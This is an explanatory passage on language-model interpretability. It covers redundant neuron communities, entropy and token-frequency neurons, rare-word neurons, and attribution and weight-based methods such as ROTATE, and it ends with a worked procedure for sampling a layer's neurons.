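Standardised activation is the number of standard deviations between a neuron's activation and its average, and kurtosis is the average fourth power of this quantity. Used alone, it was no better than shuffled communities for finding groups that control predictions, so knowing that an activation is extreme for its neuron helped little. Multiplying by the length of the output column hardly helped either, so a neuron's effect depends mainly on the direction of the column and how later layers use it. Activation still adds something, because the full score explained more passages than the gradient alone.

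### Why removing one neuron can show nothing

The researchers went on to test all 64 combinations of the six "an" neurons on 100 passages where the community had passed its tests. They removed the other neurons in the six layers, apart from the "always on" ones, and measured the average KL divergence:

| Community neurons kept | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
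| Those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Those in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the group's effect when the other five are removed, but removing only that neuron changes almost nothing. The researchers call this redundant voting. All six neurons shift the prediction in the same direction by different amounts, and several combinations of them are enough to produce the effect.

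A calculation shows how this can happen even if no neuron adjusts to the loss of another. Suppose that each of six neurons adds 2 to the log-odds of a vowel-initial word, which would be −4 without them. With all six, the log-odds are 8 and the probability is 99.97 percent. Removing one neuron lowers the log-odds to 6 and the probability to 99.8 percent. Removing three lowers the probability to 88 percent, and removing all six lowers it to 2 percent. Each neuron contributes the same amount to the log-odds, but the first removal barely changes the probability because it was already close to 100 percent.

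Gradients have the same weakness. When the probability is 99.97 percent, a small change in any one neuron barely affects it, so all six attributions are tiny. The search could still find these neurons because it ranked each one against others in the same layer on the same passage, and a near-certain prediction lowers all their scores together.

An ablation with no visible effect is poor evidence that a neuron does nothing. For example, removing a French neuron barely affected the largest Pythia model, but other neurons may have supplied the same information.

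Not every community is redundant. Another community of seven neurons copies a name from earlier in the text, such as "Delta" from the filename "Delta.exe". Removing one of these neurons, in layer 23, raised the average KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### Neurons that matter in many contexts

The 17 neurons that the researchers labeled "always on" are the simplest exception to the idea that a neuron matters only in a narrow context. On more than 20 percent of passages, each had one of the five largest effects in its layer. Their activations are not necessarily always high, since a neuron with a moderate, fairly constant activation could qualify if later layers depend on it.

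The experiments on "an" kept four of these neurons in place, so they didn't test whether the six community members would be enough without them. The four are not enough by themselves, since the divergence was 3.15 when everything else was removed.

Entropy neurons have a different general role: they make the model more or less confident without changing its preferred word. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues explained how in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024). These neurons sit in the last layer and have unusually long output columns, but the columns point in directions that contribute almost nothing when the model converts the residual stream into scores for the next token. In GPT-2 small, only about a dozen of the 768 dimensions are like this.

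The effect comes from the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream vector by a measure of its size. Suppose the part of the vector that determines the scores has length 10, and an entropy neuron adds a component of length 10 at right angles to it. The total length becomes 14.1, so normalisation shrinks every score to 71 percent of its former value, which leaves the order of the words unchanged. If the top word led its only rival by 4 points, the lead falls to 2.8 and the top word's probability drops from 98 to 94 percent.

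Stolfo and colleagues confirmed this by ablating neurons twice, once normally and once with the divisor held fixed. Ablating ordinary neurons had about the same effect on the loss both times, but ablating entropy neurons had a much smaller effect when the divisor was fixed, in some cases only a small fraction of the normal effect. A researcher who judged entropy neurons only by which words their output weights favour would conclude that they do very little. Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

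Their most detailed study of one of these neurons, number 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 small, comes close to directly testing whether high activations carry the effect. They replaced the neuron's activation with its average only on tokens where it was above average, so any change in the output came from the higher activations. They found that the neuron slightly raises the loss when the model is right, but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

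Stolfo and colleagues then gave the model 100 tokens of ordinary text followed by the same 100 tokens again. During the repeat, the model's predictions become very confident, and the activations of several entropy neurons change. Removing the above-average activations of neuron 2378 reduced the entropy (uncertainty) of the predictions by up to 70 percent. Its high activations therefore have a large effect on the output, but they depend on whether the text repeats rather than on its topic. The neuron's activation fell sharply when the researchers disabled three attention heads that detect repetition, so part of the signal comes from such heads.

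Stolfo and colleagues also identified token-frequency neurons, which move the predictions towards or away from each word's overall frequency in the training text. Those frequencies are the best prediction when there is no information about the context, and Pythia-410M's predictions move closer to them when the model is uncertain. To isolate this mechanism, the researchers ablated each neuron but restored the component of the scores that follows log frequency. For some neurons, restoring this component removed a substantial part of the ablation's effect on the loss.

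One such neuron in Pythia-410M lowers the scores of common words and raises those of rare ones. This moves the predictions closer to the real word frequencies, because the model otherwise predicts common words too often. Like the entropy neurons, this neuron influences the whole vocabulary, so the passages that activate it might have no obvious subject in common.

### Neurons that matter for rare words

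Two studies from 2025 describe a heavy tail in the sizes of different neurons' effects on the output, rather than in a single neuron's activations. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, ablated the neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M one at a time. They ranked the neurons by the average absolute change in loss when the next token was a rare but valid English word.

The ranking had three parts. At the top, 1.7 percent of neurons, or about 70 of the layer's 4,096, had especially large effects, which formed a plateau on a graph with logarithmic axes. For roughly the next 11 percent, the effect followed a power law:

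log(effect) ≈ −κ log(rank) + β

κ sets how steeply the effect declines with rank, and β sets the overall level. The effects of the remaining 87.4 percent declined faster and were close to zero. The plateau was absent early in training and developed gradually.

*Emergent Specialization* counted words in the lower half of the frequency ranking as rare. A second study by the same researchers, *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025), used several sizes of GPT-2 and Pythia. It counted only tokens below the 15th percentile as rare, after excluding the very rarest, which behaved inconsistently. About 1 percent of neurons formed the plateau for rare tokens. For more common tokens, there was no plateau and the effects declined smoothly.

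In both studies, the power law describes how effects differ across neurons, with one number for each neuron, whereas an activation distribution describes how one neuron's values differ across tokens. A power law in the effects doesn't imply heavy-tailed activations, or vice versa. If every neuron in a layer had Gaussian activations but the lengths of their output columns followed a power law, the effects could follow one too. If every neuron fired on one token in 1,000 and had an equally strong effect when it did, all their activation distributions would have heavy tails, but the graph of effect against rank would be flat.

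"Rare" can also describe the token the model has to predict, whereas a rarely active neuron responds to something rare in the text so far. A neuron that is active much of the time could therefore have a large effect on the loss for rare words. Entropy neurons are plausible candidates, because the model often gives rare words low probability, and spreading probability over more tokens affects the loss most when the model is confident in a wrong token.

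Liu and colleagues also found that the plateau neurons tend to be active together. They counted how many independent patterns were needed to capture 95 percent of the variance in a group's activations. Divided by the size of the group, the count was 0.72 to 0.81 for plateau neurons and 0.82 to 0.90 for randomly chosen ones. Neurons that share activity may partly duplicate one another, which would make single ablations understate their combined effect. Single ablations could also understate the combined effect of the 87.4 percent of neurons at the bottom of the first ranking. Liu and colleagues showed that removing any one of these neurons barely changes the model, but each of the six "an" neurons would also have looked dispensable if removed alone.

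## How should these statistics guide the choice of neurons to study?

Extreme activations and heavy tails can help a researcher choose neurons to study, as long as the choice suits the question. However, an extreme activation is a poor guide to whether a neuron affects a prediction, and a heavy tail doesn't show that a neuron has one meaning. A researcher who wants a clear example of a neuron for medical text can search in any way, because one good example is enough. Estimating what share of neurons have one meaning requires a representative sample of all neurons.

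### What each selection rule finds and misses

| Rule | What it requires | Tends to find | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| High kurtosis or skewness | Activations on a large sample | Strong, fairly rare responses; also glitches and first-token neurons | Responses so rare that noise hides them; frequently active neurons |
| Low firing rate | Activations and a threshold | Rare responses; also neurons that are merely low on average | Position neurons and others that are active much of the time |
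| Agreement across seeds | Several copies of the model | Detectors for words, letters, topics | Neurons that fire very often; anything only one copy learned |
| Contrast between datasets | Labelled text | Neurons tied to the chosen difference | Differences nobody labelled; neurons that serve both datasets |
| Attribution on a task | Prompts and gradients | Neurons that influence the prediction, however often they fire | Neurons for other tasks; some neurons with close substitutes |
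| Weights alone | Little or no text | Neurons with a clear link to certain words, even rare ones | Functions that no list of words reveals |
| Random sampling | Nothing | Every kind of neuron, in proportion | Rare kinds, unless the sample is large |

Kurtosis and firing rate are more useful together. Firing rate, measured with a well-chosen threshold, reveals responses that are too rare to raise the kurtosis, and the kurtosis of the pre-activations shows which neurons are rarely active only because their average pre-activation is low.

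In GPT-2, choosing neurons that respond alike in separately trained copies of the model gives the most interpretable sample, but few researchers can train a large model five times. This method also misses most of the very frequently active neurons, because few of them respond alike across the copies.

A random sample has no such bias but can require studying many neurons. If one neuron in 1,000 is of a certain kind, a researcher has to draw about 3,000 neurons for a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

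### Contrast between languages

Comparing datasets is useful for finding language neurons, but it has risks. Comparing activations on French and English text requires no theory of what a French neuron should look like, and it can find neurons that are too active to have a heavy tail.

However, the comparison should include more than two languages. Many of the context neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT2-medium always activate for text that isn't English. Comparing only French and English would make such a neuron look specific to French, even though it responds just as well to German. The texts should also cover the same subjects, as translations of the same documents do. Otherwise, a neuron that responds to parliamentary debate could be mistaken for a language neuron.

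A large model also has so many neurons that some will appear to differ between samples by chance. Suppose a researcher compares the average activation of each of the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B on two samples and keeps the neurons whose averages differ by more than four standard errors. If tokens were independent, about 29 neurons would pass by chance. But tokens from the same document resemble each other. With 1,000 tokens per document and a correlation of just 0.01 between any two of them, the variance of the average is 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11 times what the researcher assumed. The cutoff is then only 1.2 true standard errors, and more than 100,000 neurons would pass by chance. The researcher can avoid this by averaging each neuron's activation within each document and then comparing the document averages.

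A contrast also leaves out neurons that serve the same function in every language. Avrahamy and colleagues describe a neuron in the small Google model Gemma 2 2B whose output weights are linked to words for "until" in several languages, including the Spanish "hasta". Such a neuron could matter for French and still show no difference between French and English.

### Why a heavy-tailed sample can't represent all neurons

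Universal neurons make up 1.27 percent of the neurons in GPT2-medium. If a researcher examined all of them and found that each had exactly one meaning, the share of all the model's neurons with one meaning could still be anywhere from 1.27 to 100 percent. Examining the universal neurons more carefully would not narrow that range.

The same limit applies to any sample of neurons chosen for high kurtosis. Such a sample can't even show that heavy-tailed neurons are easier to interpret than others, because it has no comparison group. Selecting for high kurtosis also leads to overestimates of it. Some neurons rank highest because the text used to measure them happened to include a few tokens that produced extreme activations, and their kurtosis will fall on new text.

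The neurons left out include the "always on" neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, which influence predictions in all kinds of text. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Igor Shilov and colleagues also had a language model sort 5,281 of their neuron communities by function. Topic communities, such as one for football vocabulary, made up 9.0 percent of the total but covered only 3.0 percent of the passages that any of the communities explained. Grammar communities made up 2.9 percent and covered 15.3 percent. The labels may contain errors, and the counts are for groups of neurons rather than individual ones, but they suggest that a researcher who collects narrow topic detectors will have many neurons that each matter in only a small share of text.

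### Attribution and the arithmetic neurons

Attribution, which estimates a neuron's effect from its activation and gradient, avoids this bias because it doesn't depend on how often the neuron fires. Shilov and colleagues checked it against 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that Feucht and colleagues had already identified as carrying out base-10 addition, both in sums and in questions about hours, months and weekdays. Feucht and colleagues had first learned which directions in the model's activations carried the calculation, then picked the neurons whose output weights aligned with those directions.

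For each type of question, Shilov and colleagues computed attributions on 256 prompts, averaged them, and took the 40 highest-scoring neurons in the layer.

| Type of question | Known neurons | Found in the top 40 | Share recovered | Share of the top 40 already known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 28 | 17 | 60.7% | 43% |
| Hours | 26 | 20 | 76.9% | 50% |
| Months | 16 | 13 | 81.3% | 33% |
| Weekdays | 15 | 14 | 93.3% | 35% |

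The layer has 14,336 neurons, so a random sample of 40 would include an average of 0.08 of the 28 addition neurons. Attribution does far better than random selection, and it requires only one forward and one backward pass for each prompt.

The last column shows that between 20 and 27 of each top 40 neurons are not on Feucht and colleagues' list. Some may be false alarms, some may matter for another reason, such as the format of the answer, and some may be arithmetic neurons that the list omits. The check can't distinguish these cases, because the list came from another selection method that can also miss relevant neurons. The rise from 60.7 to 93.3 percent may be partly due to the size of the lists, since 15 neurons fit more easily into 40 places than 28 do.

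Attribution also depends on the researcher's choice of prompts. A neuron that adds numbers will score near zero on sentences about the weather, but that score doesn't measure its role in arithmetic. The choice of target token matters less. When Shilov and colleagues took gradients for the token that came next in the text instead of the model's top prediction, the share of passages their communities explained fell only from 9.94 to 8.88 percent.

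### Searching the weights

A rare neuron may never fire in a researcher's text, but the researcher can still inspect its weights. The simplest method is to look for large weights. GPT-2's training included weight decay, which penalises large weights, so a neuron that still has them probably does something useful. Gurnee and colleagues found that most of the neurons with the largest weights in GPT2-medium respond to the marker that opens a passage. But the neuron with the fifteenth-largest weights was an entropy neuron, which they noticed because it had less effect on the relative scores of next tokens than any other neuron in the model.

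Gurnee and colleagues also used weights to find neurons that switch off attention heads, which fetch information from earlier tokens. A head that attends only to the opening marker fetches almost nothing, because in the median head the marker's contribution is 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens. They therefore searched for neurons whose output weights would push a head's attention towards the marker. When they ablated the positive activations of the top candidate in layer 4, the head in layer 5 attended less to the marker and produced a larger output, an effect that would have been very hard to guess from the passages that activate the neuron most strongly.

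### Kurtosis over the vocabulary

Most weight-based searches compare a neuron with the words the model knows. The model's last step multiplies the residual stream vector by a matrix U to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by U instead gives

z = wU

which lists how far the neuron raises or lowers each token's score, if nothing in between interferes. Vocabulary kurtosis is the excess kurtosis of the numbers in z.

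Vocabulary kurtosis has the same formula as the kurtosis of an activation distribution, but it measures how few tokens a neuron affects, not how rarely the neuron responds. Suppose a neuron raises the scores of only 50 tokens, all equally, in a vocabulary of 256,000. Its vocabulary kurtosis is about 5,100, even if its activations are Gaussian and it is never dormant. Another neuron could respond to one rare word and have a small effect on thousands of tokens, which would give it a heavy-tailed activation distribution and a vocabulary kurtosis near zero. Vocabulary kurtosis doesn't depend on the choice of text, but it does depend on how many tokens a concept takes up. If the first neuron favoured 5 tokens instead of 50, its score would be about 51,000, and with 500 it would be about 500.

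Universal neurons in GPT-2 have heavy-tailed pre-activations, and Gurnee and colleagues found that nearly all of those in later layers also have a clear effect on the vocabulary. Some raise or lower the logits of a small set of tokens, which gives high vocabulary kurtosis. Others divide the whole vocabulary in two, for example by raising the logits of every token that begins with a space and lowering the rest. A search for high vocabulary kurtosis could easily miss this second group of neurons.

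Avrahamy and colleagues tested whether vocabulary kurtosis indicates that a neuron has a single meaning. They compared random neurons with "concept vectors", neurons that Hong and colleagues had linked to specific concepts. The median concept vector scored higher than 90 percent of random neurons from the same layers in Llama 2 7B, and 95 percent in OLMo 7B. The comparison is partly circular, since concept vectors are neurons whose favoured tokens form a coherent set. The score would also be a weak filter. If 1 percent of neurons were concept vectors, a cutoff at the 90th percentile would keep half of them, but only about one in 20 of the neurons kept would be a concept vector.

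Avrahamy and colleagues tracked the score through the training of OLMo 2 7B and found better evidence that it reflects something learned. The score began near zero, rose sharply early on, and ended highest in the middle and final layers.

### Splitting a neuron with ROTATE

Avrahamy and colleagues use vocabulary kurtosis mainly to take neurons apart. Their method, ROTATE, assumes that a neuron with several meanings has weights that mix several directions, each with high vocabulary kurtosis. It starts from a weight vector w and reflects it using a learned vector h:

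v = w − 2h(w·h)/(h·h)

The reflection keeps the length of w and changes only its direction. The method then adjusts h to minimise

loss = −λ log(1 + kurtosis of vU) + 1 − cos(v, w)

The first term rewards directions that favour a few tokens. The second keeps v close to the original weights, and λ sets the balance between the two. After finding a direction, or "channel", the method masks the tokens that stand out most in it and starts again, up to 50 times for each weight vector. It masks glitch tokens, which rarely appeared in training, from the beginning because their extreme vectors would otherwise dominate the kurtosis.

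The search needs no text, but evaluating the channels it finds does. For 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, a language model described each channel from its top tokens and the passages that best activated it. In one test, a language model wrote 40 passages that fitted the description and 40 that didn't, and the channel passed if the neuron responded significantly more to the first group. In a second test, a judge saw a passage that activated the neuron and had to pick the matching channel description out of five.

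| Layer | Descriptions that passed: ROTATE | Best SAE method | Passages matched: ROTATE | Best SAE method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 18 | 71% | 49% | 55% | 44% |
| Llama, 22 | 58% | 46% | 49% | 41% |
| Gemma, 4 | 46% | 34% | 55% | 42% |
| Gemma, 18 | 47% | 37% | 60% | 49% |

Random guessing would match 20 percent of passages. ROTATE clearly outperforms sparse autoencoder features here, although in Gemma more than half of its descriptions failed the first test.

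Ablation gave stronger results. Removing the channel that best matched a passage brought the neuron's activation on that passage close to zero, while removing another channel left it almost unchanged. The researchers had assigned each passage to the channel most aligned with it, which guarantees some difference but not a drop nearly to zero.

Channels reveal words that are missing from the whole neuron's top tokens. In a sample of 20 Gemma neurons, 97.1 percent of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 for the neuron's original weights. Their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, which is about where randomly chosen tokens would fall. The words alone therefore don't prove that a channel belongs to its neuron, and the evidence for that has to come from the ablations.

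The most useful result for choosing and describing neurons concerns moderate activations. Avrahamy and colleagues combined ROTATE's descriptions of each neuron's channels into one and compared it with a description based on the passages that activate the neuron most strongly. For passages ranked 100th to 500th by activation, a judge preferred the ROTATE description 63 to 69 percent of the time. Against another method that combined a neuron's strongest passages with the tokens it most promotes, ROTATE nearly tied on the strongest passages and did better on weaker ones. Weights therefore seem to help most at moderate activations, where descriptions based on the top examples work worst. They help least with neurons whose role doesn't involve particular words, such as entropy and position neurons, which Avrahamy and colleagues place outside the method's scope.

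### Finding context neurons with one text

Researchers can also use a model's weights to find topic neurons, which are easy to miss in a small sample of text. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Alex Gibson found hundreds of them in the first layer of GPT2-small using the weights and a single "calibration text".

The method relies on six attention heads that spread their attention widely over the preceding text and pay little regard to its content. Their combined output is roughly an average over earlier tokens. If attention weights were fixed, each token would add a fixed amount to a neuron's pre-activation. But a head's attention weights have to sum to 1, so each depends on all the other tokens through a shared divisor. Gibson showed that this divisor varies only moderately between texts for these heads. He therefore measured it once, on the calibration text, and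 treated it as a constant. That gives

contribution of the context to neuron j ≈ Σ posᵢ × cⱼ(xᵢ)

where posᵢ is the weight of position i and cⱼ(xᵢ) is the fixed amount that the token there adds. The researcher can now compute cⱼ for every token in the vocabulary and read off which words push the neuron up or down.

Gibson kept a neuron if the twentieth-largest of these amounts, ignoring sign, was above 5, so a few odd tokens were not enough. Most of the neurons he kept correspond to topics, including astronomy, religion and computer code. Neuron 704 separates Commonwealth from American English. "Favour", "colour" and "NHS" push it up, and "favor", "color" and "baseball" push it down. It never activated on the calibration text, so a search of that text for strong activations would have missed it.

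On 1,000 random web texts, the estimated contribution had a median correlation of 0.95 with the true contribution of the six heads. The estimate was too low for Bible passages, because their unusual density of common function words shifts the divisor. Some neurons also passed only because of glitch tokens.

The approach estimates only one part of the pre-activation, with "the" as the current token, so it doesn't give firing rates. It also covers only the first layer of an old model. Gibson leaves out models with rotary position encoding because, in those models, how strongly a head attends to one token relative to another can change with position. For now, the method shows that weights can be used to find rare contexts, but it can't replace running text through the models people use today.

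### How much text a rare neuron needs

If a neuron fires on each token independently with probability p, the chance that it fires at least once in n tokens is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance reaches 95 percent when n is about 3/p, which is about 300,000 tokens for a neuron that fires on one token in 100,000.

One firing shows that the neuron isn't dead but tells a researcher little about what it responds to. Fifty examples are a more reasonable minimum, and the neuron should fire 50 times in 5 million tokens on average. Since the actual number varies, a researcher who wants a 95 percent chance of at least 50 examples needs about 6.2 million tokens.

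These figures are higher when the neuron's firings cluster in a few documents. If it fires 20 times in each document that activates it, 5 million tokens contain 2.5 such documents on average and have an 8 percent chance of containing none.

| Firing rate | 95% chance of one firing | 50 expected firings | 50 expected documents, at 20 firings each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 tokens | 50,000 | 1 million |
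| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 500,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5 million | 100 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 50 million | 1 billion |

When the amount of text is limited, short excerpts from many documents are more useful than whole documents, as long as each excerpt includes enough earlier text to establish the context a neuron responds to. Researchers can also add text from chosen sources. Shilov and colleagues supplemented ten million general passages with about half a million such passages, including code in 16 languages and quiz questions. The added text helps researchers find neurons but distorts firing rates, which must be calculated from the general sample.

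When a researcher takes a fixed number of top examples from a small sample, many of a rarely firing neuron's examples may be background noise. Avrahamy and colleagues drew each neuron's 1,000 strongest examples from 2 million tokens. A neuron that fires on one token in 100,000 would fire about 20 times in that sample, so about 980 of its "activating" examples would be noise.

### A procedure for one layer

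Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of the 10,000 neurons in a SwiGLU layer have one main meaning. She collects 200,000 excerpts of 500 tokens, each from a different document, and holds out a fifth of them for testing, which leaves 80 million tokens to explore.

She records the gate value, the linear value and the activation of every neuron. Suppose the activations of 9,500 neurons have an excess kurtosis above 6, but only 1,200 of these neurons have a gate or linear value with an excess kurtosis above 1. In the other 8,300, the heavy tail may come mostly from multiplying the two values, so it is no reason to expect a rare feature. She still keeps these neurons in the study, because a very rare feature would hardly change the kurtosis of the gate or linear value.

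Next she repeats the calculation, leaving out special markers, corrupted characters and the first token of each excerpt. If 150 neurons lose nearly all their excess kurtosis, she labels them as probable position neurons or glitches. She keeps them in the layer's count but no longer treats their tails as evidence about content.

She then splits each neuron into a positive and a negative pole, which gives 20,000 poles. In layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, Avrahamy and colleagues found a neuron that reaches +2.76 on code with comparison operators and −4.53 on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". Without the split, she would have to describe this neuron as having two unrelated meanings.

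To compute firing rates, she needs one threshold for all poles. Raw activations in a gated layer aren't comparable across neurons, because halving a neuron's linear weights and doubling its output weights halves its activations without changing the model's output. She therefore multiplies each activation by the length of the neuron's output column, and counts a pole as firing when the result exceeds the layer's root-mean-square value. Repeating the analysis at half and double that threshold will show how much the results depend on it.

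Now she sorts the poles into groups by firing rate and draws 40 from each group that has enough examples, 20 from the half with higher pre-activation kurtosis and 20 from the other half. This lets her compare heavy-tailed and light-tailed poles that fire about equally often. The results in the last column are invented.

| Firing rate | Poles | Poles read | One main meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | 3,000 | 40 | 4 (10%) |
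| 1% to 10% | 9,000 | 40 | 12 (30%) |
| 0.1% to 1% | 5,000 | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| 0.001% to 0.1% | 2,400 | 40 | 32 (80%) |
| Below 0.001% | 600 | 0 | Unknown |

If she had read only the rarest group with enough text, she would have reported 80 percent. Weighting each group by its number of poles gives

0.15 × 10% + 0.45 × 30% + 0.25 × 60% + 0.12 × 80% = 39.6%

The unread poles make up 3 percent of the layer, so the estimate lies between about 40 and 43 percent. Sampling error adds roughly 8 points either way.

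For each pole, she reads 50 passages from the whole range of activations. While the text runs through the model, the program keeps five random passages in each of ten activation bands. The lowest band starts at the firing threshold, and each later band starts at 1.5 times the activation where the previous one starts. Only a few of the passages she reads therefore come from the strongest responses. She can use the weights to guess which meanings to look for in the middle bands.

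She writes a description of the pole, and the rule for what counts as one main meaning, before she opens the test excerpts. A second reader then uses the description to predict which of 50 new passages activate the pole. Half of the passages activate it, again from all bands, and the other half includes passages on similar subjects. The same reader also makes predictions from a description written for a different pole in the group. If that description does nearly as well, the original is too vague to count.

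The researcher's last step is ablation. On test tokens where the pole fires, she replaces its activation with its average on tokens where it doesn't, and compares the change in the model's predictions with the change for other poles from the same group. If little happens, she uses attribution to find neurons that influence the same predictions and removes them together, because others may compensate when only one is removed. If a pole passes the reading test but even joint removal has no effect, she has a good description of when it fires but no evidence that the model uses it on this text.
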